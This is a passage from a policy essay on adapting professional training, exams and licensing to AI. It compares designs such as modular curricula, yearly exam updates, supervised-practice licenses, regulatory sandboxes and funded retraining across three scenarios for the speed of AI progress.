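Bressman wants prescribing AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Cicero's director for health policy told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Self-interest may well play a part, as it did in the campaign against midwives, but the danger in the blood thinner example may still be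 real.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA approved it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from 2025, would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, waive rules for AI companies. In 2026 Utah's legislature passed *H.B. 320*, a revision of the state's sandbox law that covers "joint interpretation" agreements as well as waivers. Illinois, however, passed restrictions in August 2025 that prohibit AI from providing therapy and limit therapists to using it for support.

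A license for an AI system would raise problems that a personal license does not. A physician changes slowly after her exam, but a company can replace a model overnight, so a state would have to decide which updates require a new test. Retesting software is much cheaper than retesting thousands of physicians, and a state could use far more cases than a person could sit through. But a passing score is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. The threat of losing a license would also deter only the company, which has other products and may regard a penalty as a business cost.

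### Whether a license makes a skill last longer

A license reserves work for its holders, which can protect demand for them without lengthening the relevance period of their skills. Suppose a state requires a physician to approve every prescription renewal, and AI becomes so accurate that her review never improves the result. She still has work because the law requires her signature, but patients no longer benefit from her skill in assessing renewals.

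Researchers could have physicians and people without medical training review the same AI decisions to test whether physicians are needed for their skill or only because the law requires them. If patients would fare equally well with either group, only the law is keeping physicians in that role. Physicians' skill still matters if patients would fare worse without them, and it would matter even if the state repealed the requirement.

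The claim is correct for rules that name a method. If a state required nurses to keep paper charts, they would need that skill for as long as the rule lasted, even after paper charts became outdated. The rule would keep the skill in use without improving patient care.

Protected demand can also hide outdated training from schools. The German machining operators' outdated training showed up in their wages, but graduates of an outdated program in a licensed profession may keep finding well-paid jobs because the law requires employers to hire license holders. Their school would have to look for the problem in patient outcomes, complaints or tests of its former students.

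The protection that licensing rules give can also end suddenly. In Utah, the AI office and the licensing division could together suspend a prescribing rule for one company without waiting for the legislature. A student who entered medical school in fall 2026 will finish her residency in 2033 at the earliest, and she can't count on today's prescribing rules lasting until then. If they don't, her value will depend on what she can do that the software can't, such as examining a patient whose condition has changed since the last prescription.

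## Comparing institutional designs at different speeds of change

Schools, exam bodies and licensing boards must choose how to update training before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. A design that suits one pace of change may do badly at another, so a reasonable test is whether a design does tolerably well at several paces, even if it is not the best at any of them.

### Three futures and minimax regret

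The designs below face three futures:

- **Slowdown:** AI progress slows, and the tools of 2026 stay close to the best available for many years.
- **Yearly change:** Professionals get substantially different tools every year but remain responsible for the results.
- **Unsupervised AI:** AI does most of the profession's tasks reliably without human supervision.

Even a slowdown would require new training, because most current courses and exams predate the tools of 2026.

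Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options without deciding how likely each future is. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option in that future. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The scores in this table, from 0 to 100 with regrets in parentheses, are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Option | Slowdown | Yearly change | Unsupervised AI | Largest regret |
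|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, detailed curriculum | 90 (0) | 40 (40) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| Durable core with short modules | 80 (10) | 80 (0) | 35 (25) | **25** |
| Short courses only | 50 (40) | 60 (20) | 60 (0) | 40 |

Short courses score highest under unsupervised AI because students lose less time and money if the jobs disappear. The durable core ranks first overall because it never scores more than 25 points below the best option.

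Adding an option nobody wants can change the rule's answer, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the school also considers closing the program, which scores 5, 5 and 90. The best score under unsupervised AI rises from 60 to 90, so the durable core's regret there rises from 25 to 55. The largest regret for short courses is still 40, so the rule now favors them, although no score in the table has changed. A committee should therefore agree on which options are realistic before it calculates anything.

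Minimax regret also gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. If a slowdown and yearly change are equally likely, the durable core has a higher average score than short courses as long as the chance of unsupervised AI is below 50 percent. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below 50 percent, which is enough to choose the core.

### A durable core with replaceable modules

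In this design, a school decides early which slowly aging material to teach and chooses the tools late. In the earlier nursing example, this raised the share of content still relevant at graduation from 64 to 82 percent.

The American CPA exam has combined a shared core with a choice of discipline since January 2024. *The new CPA Exam, two years in* (McDonough, 2026) explains that every candidate takes three core sections, on auditing, financial reporting and taxation, and chooses one of three disciplines: business analysis, information systems or tax planning. The exam's writers can revise the information systems section for AI without changing the test for candidates who choose another discipline.

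All candidates get the same license, so employers can't tell from it which discipline someone chose. In 2025 the pass rate was 42 percent in business analysis and 78 percent in tax planning. McDonough warns against treating these rates as a measure of difficulty, since different people choose each discipline. But an exam body that offers a choice has to check that no discipline is an easier route to the license.

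Germany has tried adding shared modules to many apprenticeships at once. According to Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, the bodies that write apprenticeship rules agreed on four such modules in February 2021 and made digitalization and sustainability compulsory in all newly regulated apprenticeships from that August. The modules are only recommendations for occupations with older rules, according to *Digitisation and sustainability in every dual training* (2021) by BDA, the German employers' association.

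The new content therefore becomes binding only when an occupation's own rules are revised. BIBB's *Training regulations and how they are developed* (2025), from the federal institute that helps write the rules, reports 123 modernized sets of rules between 2011 and 2022. That is about ten a year in a system with 327 occupations. A module can't spread quickly if each program must wait for a full revision to adopt it.

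The harder problem is deciding what belongs in the core. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by chip designers from Meta and two universities, argues that students should master circuit theory and other fundamentals before adding AI skills. It argues that engineers can't judge an AI system's design decision if they have never struggled with such a decision themselves. This is the opinion of experienced practitioners, and they offer no trial to support it. They also concede that it is hard to define how much mastery is enough and expect the answer to change as AI improves.

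If a school wrongly puts a fast-aging skill in the core, replacing it can take the full lead time.

### Standards that name no tools

Under a technology-neutral standard, trainers can change the tools they teach without waiting for a new rule. German apprenticeship rules use technology-neutral wording "wherever possible", according to BIBB.

*Fachkräfte für die Wasserstoffwirtschaft* (Felkl, 2025) examines how this works for hydrogen technology. A research project found more than 100 apprenticeships whose graduates might work with hydrogen. One trains electronics technicians for machines and drives, who must learn to maintain and repair "energy storage systems". This term can mean a battery, a fuel tank or a hydrogen tank, so a firm can start teaching hydrogen work under the existing rules.

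This shows what the rules allow, which may differ from what apprentices learn. Felkl points out that trainers need more expertise and time to turn abstract goals into lessons. Rules that don't mention fuel cells also don't help a trainer justify buying one. Exam writers have to interpret the same wording, and it can be unclear what an exam will require.

Technology-neutral wording shifts the work of updating from one committee to thousands of trainers, and a firm that changes nothing may still comply. Germany's 1987 machining reform instead named CNC, and many small firms stopped training as a result. A neutral rule might have kept those training places open, but some apprentices would probably still have learned only manual methods.

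Even broad wording eventually needs revision. The rules for dental employees dated from 2001, and BIBB concluded after an investigation in 2019 and 2020 that they needed updating for digital communication, new hygiene requirements and more complex work. Neutral standards also usually assume that a person does the task. For example, the revised requirements include billing for dental services, which could stay in the rules long after AI had taken it over.

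### Exams that change every year

AICPA, the accountants' association that writes the CPA exam, typically publishes new blueprints once or twice a year, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Learn what to study for the CPA Exam* (2025). A standing policy determines when each change becomes testable. For a new accounting standard, there are two possible dates, and the later one applies:

- the first calendar quarter after the standard becomes mandatory
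- the first calendar quarter that begins six months after its publication

Outdated content leaves the exam at the same time. Because the policy sets the timing in advance, no committee has to debate each change, which removes most of the decision lag.

A large tax law was signed on July 4, 2025, and its provisions that took effect in 2024 or 2025 became testable on the CPA exam on July 1, 2026, according to McDonough. That took just under a year, compared with four years and nine months to add family law to the bar exam. The comparison somewhat favors the CPA exam, because it already covered tax, whereas NCBE was adding a whole subject.

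But the policy's timeline starts only with a dated, official change. No authority publishes a notice when accountants begin using AI agents to reconcile accounts, so the exam still depends on a practice analysis to detect that kind of change. According to The Progressive Accountant, the switch to core sections and disciplines took two years of research before there was a draft. AICPA's *Maintaining the Relevance of the Uniform CPA Examination* (2023) set the launch for January 2024. Yearly updates are therefore better at keeping an exam current with the law than with changes in how the work is done.

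Frequent updates also complicate preparation. The association of state accountancy boards recommends giving candidates 30 months to finish the exam after passing their first section, so a candidate could face two or three yearly blueprints. The dates show that the exam changes quickly, but not whether accountants who pass the updated version do better work.

### Approvals that expire

A time-limited approval ends on a set date unless someone reviews and renews it. The nursing exam's blueprint, for instance, runs until March 31, 2029. An end date guarantees that the question of updating comes up, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

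The main weakness of giving standards a fixed life is that reviews need staff. Skills England, the agency that oversees English apprenticeships, was supposed to review all of its more than 700 apprenticeship standards by August 2026. Camden (2026) reports in *Frustration at Skills England's apprenticeship review slowdown* that the agency had published only 267 revised assessment plans by late October. If 700 standards each expired after three years, an agency would have to finish about 233 reviews a year, or nearly one every working day.

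The rule for late reviews matters as much as the expiry date. If the old approval continues, the deadline has little force. If it lapses, students may be halfway through a program that no longer leads to a license. A compromise would be to let enrolled students finish but stop new admissions until the review is done. This protects students, but a slow agency could then cause a shortage of professionals.

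Agencies could also use exposure rankings to decide which programs to review first.

### Licenses earned through supervised work

Since 2024, law graduates in Oregon have been able to qualify without taking the bar exam. According to Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home*, they complete 675 hours of supervised work and submit a portfolio with eight pieces of written work, two client interactions and two negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio. Employers must provide at least 20 hours of legal work a week and pay candidates as much as other recent graduates. The hours alone take about 17 weeks full-time or 34 weeks at 20 hours a week.

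This route could adapt quickly because the portfolio comes from current work. If a firm adopts an AI drafting tool in March, a candidate can submit a brief in April that shows how she corrected the tool's draft. Nobody has to revise a blueprint first. But AI could also write most of the portfolio, so the examiners would have to rely on the supervisor to tell them how much the candidate did herself.

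Evidence about the program's results is limited. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* reports on the first five people to qualify. Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, interviews one later candidate, Bayley Rea, who had failed the bar exam and then completed the program in about seven months. Her supervisor thought the program was harder than the exam in some respects. Neither account can show whether these lawyers serve clients as well as those who passed the exam. Oregon's rules provide for a program review, which could examine complaints against both groups.

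Supervisors are the main constraint. Rea's supervisor compared the workload to one and a half times her normal caseload. In her town of about 7,000 people, Rea had to persuade one of the few law firms to take her on. If AI leads firms to hire fewer juniors, even fewer places will be available. The license may also be harder to take to another state.

Oregon's route replaces the bar exam but still requires law school, so it does little to shorten the lead time. Washington State has long let people skip law school and learn under a practicing lawyer instead. That takes four years, but these law clerks earn a salary and see current work while they train.

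### Sandboxes and certification

Utah uses its regulatory sandbox, which temporarily suspends rules, to test AI prescribing. A state could also use a sandbox to test changes to professional training. It could license 50 graduates of a shortened program under close supervision and compare their work with that of 50 graduates of the full-length program. A trial this small could easily miss a rare but serious harm, as could Utah's.

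Sandboxes would be most useful when a profession was close to letting AI work unsupervised. A board needs to find out whether human review still improves results, and it is safer to drop the review requirement in a few clinics than across a whole state. Sandboxes would be less useful in a slowdown because there would be fewer new products to test.

Replacing a license with a certification loosens the rules more permanently. People can start work before the official training is up to date, and the certifying body can change its test without waiting for a legislature. Because licensing tends to reduce employment in an occupation, removing licenses would probably let more people enter it.

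The danger is greatest where customers can't recognize bad work in time, as with the early midwives. Replacing a license changes less if employers require certification anyway, as many hospitals do for internists.

### Funded short courses

The United States and England both began funding shorter courses in 2026. American Pell Grants, which help low- and middle-income students pay for college, used to cover only courses that lasted at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. The new Workforce Pell program covers courses of 8 to 15 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions*.

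The law creating the program dates from July 4, 2025, and the detailed rules took effect on July 20, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports that by August the government had approved the first two courses, for emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana. Setting up the program and approving these courses took about 13 months, several times as long as the courses last.

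Later approvals may be faster, but AIR's *Workforce Pell* explains that each course still needs review by its college, its state and the federal government. If a college needs new approval whenever it changes a course substantially, an eight-week course could go out of date almost as easily as a degree.

England introduced ten "apprenticeship units" in April 2026, three of them on leading the adoption of AI. The Department for Education's *Apprenticeship units* lists courses of 30 to 140 hours, with public funding of £750 to £3,200 per learner. The AI units take 30 hours and are for people who already have a job, so they can teach a practicing accountant new skills but can't train someone to become an accountant.

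The company or college that teaches a unit also gives the final test, and the employer confirms the result. Because the tester has an interest in good results, a pass is weaker evidence of skill than a pass on an outside exam. The department plans to review the funding rates after six months, but that review can't show whether people learned anything useful.

Some earlier sectoral programs raised earnings substantially, while others had no detectable effect. Those results may not apply to a 30-hour course for managers, and both new schemes are too recent to have long-term results.

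### Paid retraining in mid-career

Course funding doesn't help people who can't afford to stop working, so paid retraining also replaces some of their wages. Since 2023, for example, Sweden has offered mid-career workers grants and loans that cover most of their lost pay for up to about a year of study.

In the earlier example, an architect with five years left to work would pay $30,000 to learn CAD and gain only $15,000. She would need a $15,000 subsidy to make the training worthwhile, and even then it would cost twice as much in total as it added to her income. Society might still pay for such retraining out of fairness, or because a surgeon with outdated skills is dangerous, but not to raise output.

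If the German machining operators failed to catch up because they lacked time or access to the machines, paid leave with a place in a well-equipped workshop might have prevented much of their loss, though no one tested this. The economic case for such leave is better for younger workers, who have decades to benefit.

Retraining fails if AI soon changes the new occupation too. It also takes much longer if the new occupation requires a license. A year of support, for example, covers only a fraction of a nursing degree.

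### Programs already revised for AI

Recent revisions show how schools are responding, but few of them include a rigorous evaluation. *The Capability Ladder* (Memari and Rudolph, 2026) describes a course that Utah Valley University piloted over two semesters with computing and business students. The paper's framework has five levels, from a simple trigger, such as a submitted form, to a team of AI agents. At each higher level, AI does more of the work and the student has to supervise more.

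At the level of a single agent, for example, students set up an AI system that summarizes requests and flags uncertain ones. They hand in its output with a checklist of what they verified, and they specify the point at which a person must approve the result. This tests a skill that could remain useful after any particular product is replaced. Memari and Rudolph call the pilot exploratory and don't claim that it improved students' job prospects.

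In *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) describe how the physics department at the University of Colorado Boulder started with its teachers, holding a series of workshops that helped them adapt to AI. Earlier reforms of science teaching spread methods that researchers had already tested, but AI reached classrooms before there was good evidence on how to teach with it. AI tools also change faster than earlier technology. Major new kinds of calculator arrived roughly ten years apart, while an AI tool may be obsolete within a semester. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein therefore recommend organizing reform around ways of teaching rather than particular tools. The workshops illustrate this approach but don't test whether students learned more.

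The best evaluation so far is the 2026 trial at 19 universities, in which classes with instructor-designed AI tools did better on exams. But most of those classes used AI to teach existing subjects, so the trial can't show whether graduates use AI well at work. Universities could find out by introducing a revised course in randomly chosen classes first, then giving all students the same AI-written work to check. They would have initial results within a year and could follow the graduates into their jobs.

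### The case for slow standards

Stable standards make credentials easier to interpret. An employer comparing nurses who qualified in 2027, 2030 and 2033 can assume that all three met the same requirements. If the requirements changed substantially every year, the employer would need to know what each year's license covered.

Standards that change slowly also protect students from fads. Memari and Rudolph warn that some schools are rebuilding courses around the newest tools and risk losing the foundations students need to use any tool. A student who spends a semester on a product that disappears loses more time than one who learned it at work in a few weeks.

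The best evidence for updating curricula slowly is that the German apprenticeship updates raised graduates' wages only from the third group of apprentices onward. If the delay occurred because firms needed practice in teaching the new material, changing it every year would have prevented the gain. More frequent updates might also repeatedly lower older workers' wages.

But these arguments are about standards and large reforms, and a course can change while its standard stays the same. A school can keep the requirement that nurses recognize a deteriorating patient while replacing the monitoring software it uses in class. Waiting can also harm people. The first patients to have keyhole gallbladder surgery would have been safer if hospitals had required supervised practice sooner.

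### If the work itself goes

An opposite objection is that faster updating can't save a profession whose work disappears. Suppose a profession trains 1,000 people a year and AI reduces openings to 200 a year. Even with a perfect curriculum, 800 graduates won't find the work they trained for. A program that looks modern could worsen the shortage of jobs by attracting more students.

In that situation, the number of students a school admits and how easily they can move to another occupation matter more. Courses that count toward several occupations keep students' options open, and income support gives people time to retrain. Where the law still requires a human signature, a board would also have to decide whether the signature protects anyone.

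This objection is right about unsupervised AI, but it is a poor reason to stop updating now. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists shows the danger of acting too early. Even if the forecast is eventually correct, people may have many years of work first. If a nurse graduates in 2030 and her main tasks disappear in 2038, her patients still benefit from her up-to-date training for eight years. Some people would also need to master the work to establish that the AI was reliable.

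### How the designs do in each future

Some of these designs can make up for weaknesses in others. For example, neutral standards fail when trainers don't know the new technology, but funded short courses could teach it to them.

In the table, E marks judgments that rest at least partly on evidence from past or current programs, and R marks those that rest on reasoning alone. No licensed profession has yet reached the stage of unsupervised AI, so every judgment in that column is marked R.

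| Design | Slowdown | Yearly change | Unsupervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable core with modules | Good, if the core is well chosen (R) | Good, if modules don't wait for full revisions (R) | Poor, unless the core counts toward other occupations (R) |
| Technology-neutral standards | Good; existing German rules can cover hydrogen (E) | Good, if trainers have time and equipment (R) | Poor; rules may describe work people no longer do (R) |
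| Yearly exam updates | Good for new laws and accounting standards (E) | Mixed; new ways of working have no official start date (R) | Poor (R) |
| Time-limited approvals | Mixed; reviews can run late (E) | Poor without many more reviewers (R) | Mixed; expiry forces a decision on whether to continue (R) |
| Supervised-practice routes | Workable on a small scale (E) | Good, if employers offer enough places (R) | Poor; few trainee jobs remain (R) |
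| Regulatory sandboxes | Limited use (R) | Mixed; small trials can miss rare harm (R) | Good for testing whether people are still needed (R) |
| Certification instead of a license | Good only where customers can judge the work (E) | Same, with faster entry (R) | Good; no license reserves the work for people (R) |
| Funded short courses | Mixed effects on earnings (E) | Good for updating people already trained (R) | Poor, unless they lead to other work (R) |
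| Paid mid-career retraining | Good for younger workers, costly for older ones (R) | Good, but people may need it repeatedly (R) | Good, if other occupations are hiring (R) |
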